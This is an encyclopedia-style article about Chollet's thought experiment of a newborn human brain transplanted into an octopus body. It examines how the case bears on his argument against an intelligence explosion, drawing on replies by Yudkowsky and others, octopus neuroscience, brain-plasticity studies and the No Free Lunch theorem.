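# Chollet's thought experiment of a human brain in an octopus body

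## The thought experiment and the argument it serves

In November 2017 François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher then at Google, asked what would happen to a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus. He thought it would probably fail to control the body and soon die. The case takes up a few lines of a long essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that a machine able to design better machines would start a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence. Chollet used the octopus to support a broader view, that intelligence exists only in relation to a body, an environment, a culture and a set of problems. On this view intelligence is "situational". (The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published an "octopus test" in 2020, but theirs is a different thought experiment, about whether a system can learn what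 words mean from text alone.)

### The essay and its target

In 2017 programmers knew Chollet mainly as the creator of Keras, a free code library for building deep-learning systems, which are neural networks with many layers that learn from data. He published the essay on the website Medium as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but the title seems to have changed later. Mind Matters' *The “superintelligent AI myth”*, a commentary by the software architect Brendan Dixon, still gave the original title in November 2018. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated copy of the opening is titled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. It is unclear when Chollet made the change. The new wording matters a little, because an argument too weak to prove something impossible may still give good reasons to find it unlikely.

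The essay begins with the statistician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an explosion would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Chollet complained that this idea had taken hold among AI researchers. He cited a 2015 email survey in which 29% of respondents called an intelligence explosion "likely" or "highly likely" and a further 21% considered it a serious possibility.

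The version Chollet attacked starts with a "seed AI", a first AI whose general problem-solving ability slightly exceeds that of humans. In his description, somebody soon builds this AI, it designs better AIs, and the process repeats until, in a short time, machine intelligence has passed human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term in 1998. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he accepted the description as more or less what he had meant, but said he would now ask a wider question, about how the power of a cognitive system grows with more resources and further optimisation. He pointed out that programs that play the board game Go had recently improved very fast without anything he would call a seed AI.

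*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three related ideas by role. The "singularity" is the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement is the mechanism that drives the process. In this usage, self-improvement is recursive when it raises a system's capacity to improve, not just its score on some task. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, likewise separates the assumption that artificial agents will learn to improve their own intelligence from the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate.

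In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and gave science as an example, since science produces technology, which produces better instruments for science. But he denies that such a loop typically ends in an intelligence explosion, so the disagreement is over how fast and how far the process would go.

### The brain on the sea floor

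Chollet's first objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion was that its proponents imagine intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve without limit, whatever its situation. (Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no major technical writer on the subject who believed this.) Chollet cited the No Free Lunch theorem against the brain-in-a-jar view. Under the theorem, all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. He then offered what he considered more concrete evidence, that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialised. The AI programs of 2017 played Go or sorted images into 10,000 known categories, he wrote, the intelligence of an octopus is specialised in "the problem of being an octopus", and human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human.

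In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet then imagines "a freshly-created human brain in the body of an octopus", living at the bottom of the ocean. He asks whether it would "even learn to use its eight-legged body" and whether it would "survive past a few days".

Chollet specifies a "freshly-created" brain, meaning one with no experience, and his own answer speaks of a baby's brain, so it brings no adult knowledge to the octopus body. He also assumes a proper graft, which sets aside whether a human brain would fit and whether surgeons could join the right nerves. He answers that the brain would "most likely" not gain adequate control of its senses and limbs, and that it would die quickly.

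His reason is that a human brain starts out with "hardcoded conceptions of having a body with hands that can grab", a mouth that sucks, and eyes set in a head that turns. He mentions the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which rotates the eyes against the movement of the head to keep the gaze steady. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) classes this reflex among "low-level priors", along with the palmar grasp reflex, which closes a baby's hand around whatever touches the palm. A prior is an assumption that a learner has before it gathers any experience, so a sensorimotor prior is an inborn assumption about one's own senses and limbs. Chollet argues that infants rely on such priors to take control of their bodies quickly.

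A human brain in an octopus body would have two handicaps. It would bring assumptions that no longer fit, such as the expectation of hands, and it would lack the ones that Chollet supposes an octopus is born with, which suit its arms and life in the sea. Lacking useful assumptions might only slow learning, whereas wrong assumptions that never change might prevent it permanently. Chollet's wording favours the more severe outcome, because he says that human preconceptions are *required* before human intelligence can start to control even a human body.

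Chollet then goes beyond reflexes, mentioning Noam Chomsky's argument that the ability to develop language is innate and suggesting that the brain's specialisation may extend to social behaviour and common sense. An eye reflex is tied to a particular arrangement of eyes and head, so it could misfire in another body. But an innate ability to learn language or reason about causes need not be tied to a body in that way. His argument depends on these abilities being useful only in human circumstances, which does not follow from their being innate.

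The case also changes several things at once, giving the brain a strange body and a strange habitat and removing all human company. Chollet believed, based on reports of feral children, that human intelligence does not develop without human culture. On that view, the brain would struggle on the sea floor even if the body suited it.

### The argument in five steps

Chollet did not number his argument, but it runs roughly like this:

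1. A new human brain in an octopus's body would fail to control the body and would die.
2. It would fail because its abilities rest on assumptions about a human body and a human life.
3. Every intelligent system is specialised in this way, so there is no general intelligence.
4. So nobody can raise a system's intelligence without limit by improving its brain alone.
5. So there will be no intelligence explosion.

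The octopus case bears directly on only the first two steps. Nobody has run the experiment, so even the claim that the brain would fail is a prediction, and any support for it comes from what we know about infants, brains and bodies. Failure to survive would not be enough to support the explanation in step 2, because a human newborn left alone on a beach would also die within days, and nobody would attribute that to its priors. Whether the brain would ever learn to move the arms is a much better test of the explanation than survival.

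Step 3 generalizes from one brain to all intelligent systems. A failed transplant could show, at most, that human brains are not all-purpose. It would not show anything about a machine trained from the start to control many different bodies. To reach a conclusion about every system, Chollet needs other cases and some reason to expect no exceptions. He has to get these from his examples of Go programs and image classifiers and from the No Free Lunch theorem.

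The limit on improving brains (step 4) depends on Chollet's premise that intelligence grows only through "a co-evolution of the mind, its sensorimotor modalities, and its environment", much as speeding up one conveyor belt does not increase a factory's output. This claim about bottlenecks could be true even if a human brain could easily control an octopus's arms. It also does not follow from the claim that every intelligent system is specialised, because one such system might specialise in designing AI systems, the one talent a seed AI needs. Yudkowsky similarly noted that natural selection never adapted human brains to building AI, whereas a machine might be specialised in programming.

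A limit on intelligence is also compatible with an explosion. Good's hypothesis requires a fast rise to a level far above the human one, but that rise can eventually stop. A limit would rule out an explosion only if it were low or if progress towards it were slow.

Chollet's other arguments do not depend on the octopus case. Another article by Mind Matters (2018) quotes his argument that, out of billions of human brains, none has on its own designed an intelligence greater than itself. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have achievements to match, and that science makes roughly linear progress while consuming exponentially growing resources. A reader who accepts everything he says about the octopus would still need further argument to reach his conclusion.

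### Universal and general intelligence

Step 3, the claim that there is no general intelligence, could mean two things. It could mean that there is no *universal* intelligence, the ability to do well at every possible problem. Or it could mean that there is no *general* intelligence in the ordinary sense, the ability to learn to do well across a broad range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. General intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, whereas universal intelligence is absolute.

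The 2017 essay supports both readings. In its body, Chollet puts the word "general" in quotation marks and immediately appeals to a theorem about all possible problems, which suggests that he meant universal intelligence. But his own summary of the essay, reproduced in Florent Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, omits the quotation marks: "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The octopus comparison also suggests the stronger claim, since it treats humans and octopuses as specialists of the same sort, each confined to its own problem.

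Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet drew the distinction himself. He rejected universal intelligence as a goal for AI research and described general intelligence as a spectrum that depends partly on a system's scope, the range of tasks over which one judges it. He also wrote that people may eventually build systems that have a broader scope than humans or generalise better, and that such systems would be more intelligent than humans. In the interview with Fridman he said that all intelligent systems have some degree of generality, although they are always specialised. These statements are hard to reconcile with the stronger reading of his 2017 argument, and the weaker reading is probably the fairer account of what he believes.

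On the weak reading, step 3 denies only universal intelligence, and hardly anyone will object. Yudkowsky agrees that humans "aren't absolutely general", and says they would stop functioning in a universe where the past gave no guide to the future. But a seed AI only needs to be good at problems that occur in our universe, above all AI design, so the weak reading does little to support steps 4 and 5. The strong reading would help, because a seed AI with no breadth of ability would be much less alarming, but it requires far more evidence than one brain that cannot control one body.

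### The first replies

Yudkowsky wrote the longest answer, going through the essay almost passage by passage. He said at the start that he only wanted to judge whether Chollet's arguments against an intelligence explosion were valid, not to prove that one will happen.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave a shorter and angrier response in *Quickies*, a blog post of December 2017. He found some valuable criticisms in the essay but nothing close to a proof of "the impossibility advertised in the title". He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the opposite near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity.

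Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, read the essay because of Aaronson's complaint and was surprised to agree with parts of it. He accepted that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals change history. But he rejected the title and thought scientific progress had been accelerating because scientists use earlier results to make more progress.

Less prominent readers discussed whether intelligence can be general. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that the No Free Lunch theorem leaves room for relatively general reasoners. In *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the blogger aqsalose noted that real octopuses solve the problems of their own underwater life, but it is difficult to get them to work on problems that do not interest them. The blogger asked whether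 this is a limit of octopus intelligence or evidence that intelligence is situational, but did not settle on an answer.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know how the brain would fare on the sea floor. He called that "an empirical question" and doubted that it was very relevant.

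## Would a human brain fail in an octopus's body?

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog, but most of them lie outside its brain. In *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, the philosopher Carls-Diamante (2022) reports that 350 million are in the arms, 120 to 180 million are in the two optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes, and only 45 to 50 million are in the central brain. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect these parts. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* reports 200 to 300 suckers on each arm. Each sucker has thousands of sensory cells, so there are too few fibres to carry a separate signal from every cell to the brain.

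### How an octopus moves its arms

An octopus's arm controls much of its own movement. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001) severed the connection between arm and brain and stimulated the arm by touch or electricity. The arm extended almost exactly as it does in an intact animal. They concluded that the arm's own circuits contain the basic programme for the movement. Carls-Diamante describes older work on amputated arms, whose suckers kept grasping for up to three hours and gripped harder than those of a whole octopus.

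An octopus's brain has to specify few details of an arm's movement. In *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, Levy and Hochner (2017) estimate that it controls only three or four quantities when an arm reaches for something. Two set the direction of the arm's base, one drives a wave of stiffening that pushes a bend along the arm, and a possible fourth sets how far the arm lengthens. To bring food to its mouth, the octopus stiffens the arm into three segments with a temporary elbow. One wave of muscle activity starts at the food and another at the base of the arm, and the elbow forms where they meet, so the brain does not have to calculate its position. In crawling, each arm pushes in one fixed direction, and the octopus chooses from moment to moment which arms push.

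The human cortex contains maps of the body, in which each body part has its own patch and parts with many sensors or muscles get more space. Levy and Hochner argue that such maps are useful because a skeleton has few joints and a fixed layout, and that they would be ineffective for eight arms that can bend anywhere. In *Nonsomatotopic Organization of the Higher Motor Centers in Octopus* (2009), Zullo, Sumbre and colleagues looked for such a map by stimulating the highest movement centres of the octopus brain in freely moving animals. They found no site where stimulation moved only one arm. Stronger stimulation produced more complex movements, and the components of these movements were spread over wide regions of the brain.

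The arms do contain maps, however. *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2025) found that the nerve cord running down each arm is segmented, and that the nerves from each sucker keep their spatial order inside it. *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* (Olson and Ragsdale, 2026) compares this cord to a spinal cord and traces fibres along its length that could coordinate distant parts of the same arm. *Octopus Study Reveals ‘an Entirely New Way of Designing a Nervous System’* (UChicago Biological Sciences) describes other nerve cords that link arms on opposite sides of the animal.

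The octopus brain still does more than start and stop its arms. Tamar Gutnick, formerly of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), and her colleagues trained six octopuses to push one arm through a Y-shaped maze that hid both the arm and the food. Five learnt which side to choose, according to OIST's *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*. Another six had to tell a rough tube from a smooth one by touch, and again five succeeded. The animals could then do the task with arms they had not used in training. Gutnick took this as evidence that the brain learns the task from information that only the arm in the maze can supply.

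### What Chollet left open

Chollet did not say how much of the octopus's nervous system would remain after the human brain went in. The arms are part of the body, so the natural assumption is that they keep their 350 million neurons. In that case the human brain would not have to control each muscle. It could produce a useful reach with the few signals that start and aim it, but it would have to discover those signals, because the arms' circuits evolved to work with an octopus brain.

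The task would be far harder if the arms lost their neurons. Levy and Hochner think calculating the movements of eight such arms centrally would take enormous computing power. A human brain would probably fail at this, but an octopus brain probably would too, so the failure would not be evidence that human brains are specialised for human bodies.

It is also unclear whether the human brain would receive raw signals from the eyes or the output of the optic lobes, because anatomists usually count the lobes as separate from the central nervous system but sometimes include them in it.

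The eye reflex that Chollet mentioned might do less harm than he supposed. It counters turns of the head, but an octopus has almost no neck and, in Levy and Hochner's recordings, keeps its head level as it moves. But Levy and Hochner think it does so by adjusting the stiffness of its arms, which a human brain would have to learn to do.

### Failing at first or failing for good

Any human newborn would die if left alone, whereas hatchlings of at least one octopus species, *Octopus bimaculoides*, already show the complex behaviour of adults. But if somebody fed and protected the transplanted brain for years, would it ever gain control of the arms?

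Yudkowsky used a biased coin to explain what is at stake here. Suppose someone has seen *M* heads and *N* tails and wants to estimate the chance of heads on the next flip. Laplace's rule of succession gives:

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that, before the first flip, every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count. The estimate therefore starts at 1/2 and moves towards the frequency the learner observes. After four heads and no tails, for example, it is 5/6.

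Yudkowsky wrote that the human motor cortex, which directs movement, could be like a rule that always predicts heads with probability 0.73, however many tails come up. Or it could be like a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. This learner also starts at 0.73, because (72 + 1) / (72 + 26 + 2) = 73/100, but it adjusts its prediction as it sees more flips.

Both learners now get a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, and we assume the flips match this rate exactly. After 100 flips, the preloaded learner has counted 79 heads and 119 tails, including the imaginary ones, so its estimate is 80/200, or 0.40. After 1,000 flips, its estimate is 143/1,100, or 0.13. The table also includes a learner with about ten times as much imaginary experience and one with none.

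| Flips seen | Fixed rule | Preloaded with 72 heads, 26 tails | Preloaded with 729 heads, 269 tails | No preloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The fixed rule and the preloaded learners make the same prediction at first, so we can't tell from an early failure which of them the motor cortex resembles. How quickly a preloaded learner adapts also depends heavily on the strength of its prior. Yudkowsky suggested that his learner could reach an estimate of 0.07 after another thousand flips, which is still nearly twice the true rate. The learner with ten times as much imaginary experience needs ten times as many flips to get equally far. A strong enough prior would therefore be as deadly as a fixed rule for an animal that has to eat within a week.

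A brain could also be flexible, but not in the way an octopus body requires. Elsewhere in his reply, Yudkowsky describes a coin that alternates strictly between heads and tails. Laplace's rule uses only the counts of heads and tails, so its estimate of the probability of heads settles near 1/2, even though the pattern makes each flip predictable. A motor cortex that organises movement by body part might have similar trouble with an octopus arm, which has no fixed parts between its base and its tip. It might adapt easily to longer or weaker limbs but never find a good way to control an octopus arm. Nobody knows whether the human motor cortex is limited in this way.

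### People at a console

Yudkowsky thought little depended on the answer, since people can learn with more than their motor cortex. He imagined putting some humans at a console and giving them "a weird octopus-like robot to learn to control". He expected them to do better using their full capacity for deliberate learning than the motor cortex would alone. People already drive cars and fly planes, neither of which existed when human brains evolved.

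Yudkowsky also saw no reason to treat the human motor cortex as the best possible one. He argued that if our ancestors had sometimes found themselves in randomly generated bodies, evolution would probably have given us a motor cortex that could adapt to an octopus's body. He suggested that an artificial system might gain the same flexibility by practising on many simulated bodies. Alternatively, people could use Keras, Chollet's software, to train a program to control the arms. Yudkowsky considered this last case the closest to a seed AI, which could also build a tool for a task it could not do directly.

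The console example is persuasive about what humans can eventually learn to control, but it does not show that Chollet was wrong about a new brain connected directly to the arms. The people at the console are adults who can form a plan, notice that it has failed and try another, which a newborn brain cannot do. They also use controls that an engineer has already built to fit human hands.

An adult brain in the octopus's body would be an intermediate case. It could reason about its situation, and if the arms kept their own neurons, they might turn a few simple commands into a complete movement, a little like the robot's controls. But the brain would have spent decades practising with human limbs, and its circuits would change less easily than a baby's.

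### Brains with unfamiliar inputs

Nobody has put one species' brain in another's body, but researchers have changed what reaches an animal's brain and studied how well it adapts. The best-known experiments rerouted vision in newborn ferrets. Surgeons damaged one of the places where nerve fibres from the eyes normally end and cut the pathway that brings sound to the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex. Researchers operate at birth because fibres from the thalamus are still growing towards the cortex then, as *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains.

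In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets with this rewiring perceive light as light or as sound. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), the ferrets learnt to go left for a light presented to the normal side and right for a sound. When a light then reached only the rewired side, they went left, so they apparently perceived it as a light. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, a companion study also published in 2000, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found groups of cells in the rewired auditory cortex that responded to lines at the same angle. Visual cortex normally has this arrangement, although the map in the rewired ferrets was less orderly.

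These ferrets resemble Chollet's case in one important respect, because a very young brain received input its inborn wiring had not prepared it for. But the input came from ordinary ferret eyes, and the animals had ferret bodies and one normal half of the brain to learn with. The experiments are also about a sense, whereas Chollet's main question is about controlling limbs.

In *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, Meredith and Allman (2012) used a drug to damage the hearing of three young ferrets. They recorded from 132 neurons in the main auditory area once the animals had matured, and found that 72% responded to touch, compared with 1% in ferrets that could hear. An earlier study had found that touch also takes over this area in ferrets deafened as adults. This is good evidence that cells can come to respond to a different sense,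 but weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's side of the argument, because a neuron that responds to touch does not necessarily help the animal do anything new.

In the LessWrong discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter mentioned experiments in which gene therapy made monkeys' eyes sensitive to an additional colour after their brains had developed, and the monkeys came to use it. The commenter guessed that a human brain could learn to use eight legs, especially if it had them from birth, but knew of no case of a human or an ape doing so. The experiments are useful evidence about the difference between newborn and adult brains, but an extra colour in an otherwise unchanged eye is a very small change compared with an octopus's body.

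One octopus had nine arms because one front arm had split in two. *The Persistence of Memory* (2025) reports that it used both branches and, like other octopuses, preferred its rear arms for moving around. The extra arm was a modest change of body for an octopus. If each branch had its own nerve circuits, as octopus arms normally do, the brain may have needed to learn very little. A human brain might benefit in the same way if the octopus's arms kept their neurons.

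Brains may be less flexible than the ferrets suggest. They are most open to new input during critical periods early in life. The usual explanation, described in *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), is that the inhibitory circuits and other brakes that later keep connections stable have not yet matured. Chollet's newborn brain would have these periods ahead of it, while an adult brain would have lost most of the advantage. Adults do keep some flexibility. *Temporary Visual Deprivation Causes Decorrelation of Spatiotemporal Population Responses* mentions adult ferrets that became better at locating sounds off to the side after a long time without vision.

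Makin and Krakauer go further and dispute the usual interpretation of the experiments on newborn animals. They argue that when an area of cortex seems to take on a new function, it is strengthening abilities it already had, within a structure that is largely settled from the start. If they are right, the ferrets' auditory cortex could handle vision because the necessary machinery was already there, and the experiment does not show that cortex can learn any function. This supports Chollet's position, since it implies that even a newborn brain has limits that practice will not remove, but it does not establish whether controlling an octopus's arm is beyond those limits.

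A newborn human brain would probably learn to get some use out of arms that kept their own neurons, if somebody kept it alive long enough. It would probably never move them as well as an octopus does. Both judgements are extrapolations from much smaller changes, and the second is easier to defend.

### Feral children

Chollet based his claim about human culture on children who grew up in the wild from their earliest years. He wrote that they "become effectively animals" and can no longer acquire language or human behaviour when they return to civilisation. He admitted that the evidence is scarce.

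Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to sight. The human visual cortex does not develop well without visual input, but this does not mean that all the information it needs is stored in the environment. Light was always present as the visual cortex evolved, so there was no selection pressure for one that could develop in the dark. He thought that if a tenth of our ancestors' children had grown up in total darkness, we would very likely have evolved a way to develop sight without light, such as a retina that generates simple shapes and sends them to the brain.

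In the same way, human children have always grown up among other people, so their brains may well have come to rely on that. Feral children therefore do not show that culture contains too much information for genes to encode, because evolution never had to produce brains that could develop without other people. Engineers may still be able to solve a problem that evolution has not. Yudkowsky pointed out that no animal has wheels for limbs or bones of steel, yet people build cars and skyscrapers.

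Yudkowsky's reasoning also supports part of Chollet's case. Human brains have always come with human bodies, so we should expect them to rely on having hands and a head that turns. Yudkowsky wrote that if the visual cortex were a blank slate, it should easily take control of octopus eyes, but he does not believe it is one.

The LessWrong commenter thought Chollet had contradicted himself, because if children who grow up without human culture turn out so differently, much of human intelligence cannot be hardcoded. Chollet could answer that a child needs inborn reflexes to get started and other people to develop further.

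## Would failure show that there is no general intelligence?

If the transplanted brain never learnt to control the arms, that would show only that one learner had failed at one task. In the third step of his argument, however, Chollet claims that every intelligent system is specialised, so there is no general intelligence. In 2017 he used the octopus to illustrate this claim, which he thought mathematicians had already proved. "We know this for a fact", he wrote, citing the No Free Lunch theorem.

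### The No Free Lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no free lunch theorem in 1997 for methods that search for the best solution to a problem. Wolpert had proved a version for learning from examples a year earlier, and it is easier to follow. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem for problems in which a learner sorts things into two classes. Averaged over all such problems, weighted equally, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right.

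There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions that give 0 or 1 for each of three inputs. A learner sees that the first two outputs are 1 and has to guess the third. Only two functions still fit, "1, 1, 1" and "1, 1, 0". If all eight were equally likely at the start, these two are equally likely now, and any guess is right half the time. With more inputs, the same would be true even after a million ones in a row.

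Now suppose that "all ones" is three times as likely as "1, 1, 0". A learner who guesses 1 is right 75% of the time, and one who guesses 0 is right 25% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it requires the two possibilities to have equal weight.

Equal weighting also makes the theorem too sweeping to support Chollet's argument. Under it, a human, an octopus and a coin toss all do equally well, so the theorem cannot show that humans are specialised in being human, or that a Go program is narrower than the people who wrote it. The theorem rules out universal intelligence, but not general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

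Goldblum and colleagues also describe a version without the equal weights, in which every learner does badly at some task that another learner does perfectly. This fits the octopus better, since controlling the arms might be such a task for a human brain. But we can't infer from one such task how many others there are, or whether any of them matter.

Aaronson called the theorem trivial. It means only that nobody can beat brute-force search "on random instances of an optimization problem", and he thought citing it to say anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* argued similarly that most possible data contain no useful pattern, so the theorem matters only where all data are equally likely, and a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform humans in this universe. This objection to Chollet's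 use of the theorem seems right, but it leaves open how much pattern our universe contains and how much of it a single learner can exploit.

### More general and less general predictors

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky ranked four ways of predicting coin flips by the variety of worlds in which they do well. The lowest is a fixed rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads from the counts so far, does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips and also adapts to coins with other biases. But it ignores order, so it can't detect a repeating cycle such as heads, tails, tails. A human soon spots the cycle and gets nearly every flip right.

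The most general predictor on the list is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It starts with every sequence that a computer program could produce and halves a sequence's weight for each extra bit in its program. The three-to-one odds in the example above would mean that the program for "all ones" was about 1.6 bits shorter. Each new flip eliminates the programs that predicted it wrongly. The method can learn any pattern that a short program generates, including patterns no human would find. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the method serves only as an ideal.

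The ideal is not fully neutral, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls this the theory's main limitation, since someone could choose a language that makes any finite set of data look simple. Yudkowsky answers that the choice has only a bounded effect on how much evidence the method needs. That is true, but the bound may be large compared with the experience any real learner gets.

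Even so, the ranking is enough to show that "no general intelligence" does not follow from the theorem. One predictor can be more general than another without being universal, provided the world has patterns. In a world of pure coin tosses, the more general predictors would do only slightly worse than somebody who always answered 50%.

Yudkowsky wrote that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". The Moon is unlike anywhere humans evolved, but past experience is still a good guide there because physical facts, such as the charge of an electron, are the same as on Earth.

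Chollet could reply that astronauts took Earth's air with them, in suits that a whole industrial society had designed, and that a lone human brain could not reach the Moon any more than an octopus could. The Moon landings are better evidence about humans with their culture and tools than about a single brain. But they still count against treating humans and octopuses as the same sort of specialist, since nothing octopuses do takes them so far from the conditions in which they evolved.

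### Do real problems have simple patterns?

Goldblum and colleagues tried to measure what Yudkowsky had assumed. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. At most one in 512 strings of zeros and ones of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. If every possible dataset were equally likely, almost all datasets would therefore be incompressible, and nobody could learn anything from them.

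Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real image and tabular datasets, and for most datasets the labels compressed far more than random labels would.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on data the networks were not designed for. Engineers design these networks for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Goldblum and colleagues gave them tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each column into a pixel, so which pixels were neighbours was arbitrary. The networks still predicted well. This is a little like the octopus case, because a learner with built-in assumptions received input that did not fit them, and training overcame the mismatch. However, the task was much easier, and the networks did not have to keep a body alive while they learnt.

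Another experiment used number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences with longer formulas, and its larger versions preferred short formulas more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but untrained GPT-2 models with random settings also produced simple sequences far more often than complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems, and that nobody should cite the No Free Lunch theorems as a reason why much of machine learning or science can't be automated.

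*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) reports a similar result for Boolean functions, which turn a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. Complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but the networks' bias towards simple functions was strong enough to offset this.

A preference for simplicity can also mislead. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that networks with little data learn simple but unreliable shortcuts, and learn more complex features only when more data justify the complexity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, doubt that the preference explains much by itself. They point out that although classical learning theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a whole class of models to reliable prediction, no theorem does the same for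 the simplicity of the one model a network learns. The claim that a simple learned model will predict well is therefore a substantial assumption, and calling it "Occam's razor" makes it look safer than it is.

Another reason for caution about the datasets is that people collected them, and people mostly record problems they already understand well enough to care about. The datasets may therefore contain more of the patterns that suit human-built learners than the universe's problems do as a whole. They are good evidence that one learner can cover many human problems, but weaker evidence about other problems.

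### Chollet's position in 2019

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet no longer drew his conclusion directly from the theorem. He accepted that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems, because the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. He still held that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions about it. He wrote that human priors are the source of our ability to generalise and do not limit it.

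Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for its priors, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks unknown in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because programmers can write it into a system directly or produce it with unlimited training data. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

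Chollet still held that humans are highly specialised, and he compared intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the East African savanna, yet people climb Everest, swim the Channel and play basketball, because evolution favours adaptability. Fitness is therefore general to a degree, but even a very fit person would not last long on Venus or in interstellar space. Chollet thinks the human mind is just as badly suited to most conceivable tasks.

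Chollet also gives examples of problems that people find hard. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a flat surface. When the goal is the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest methods, which builds a route by repeatedly choosing the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes together well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and effectively not at all in four. He connects this pattern with brain mechanisms that evolved for navigating in two dimensions.

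These puzzles are better evidence than the comparison with fitness. The claim that the mind suits only a small share of conceivable tasks depends on how the tasks are counted, and counting them all equally brings back the weighting Chollet had just set aside. The longest-route puzzle shows, without any such count, that human ability has gaps even among simple and orderly problems. It can be stated in one sentence, has a clear structure, and differs by a single word from a puzzle that people are good at.

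But people also devised the method that outperforms them at the task. Chollet acknowledges that people are more general when they work together or use tools, though he calls the gain incremental and says it falls short of universality.

### Three kinds of priors

Chollet sorts human priors into three kinds. Sensorimotor priors concern a person's own senses and limbs, and include the eye and grasp reflexes. Meta-learning priors govern how people learn, for example by assuming that the world has parts made of smaller parts and that things move continuously through space and time. Knowledge priors are about the outside world, and include the assumptions that objects hold together and do not suddenly vanish, that some objects pursue goals, and that small numbers can be added.

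Chollet equates the meta-learning priors with intelligence and thinks any fair comparison between humans and machines must account for the knowledge priors. But he considers sensorimotor priors "too specific to be of interest" for human-like AI, unless somebody wants to build an artificial human body.

Chollet did not apply this classification to his octopus, but doing so seems to make the case weaker evidence about intelligence. In 2017 he blamed the brain's inability to control the body on priors such as the expectation of hands, all of which are sensorimotor. If he was right, the cause of the failure would be the one kind of prior he sets aside when he discusses human-like intelligence. The brain's other priors might still serve it quite well, since objects such as rocks hold together on the sea floor and animals such as crabs flee from predators.

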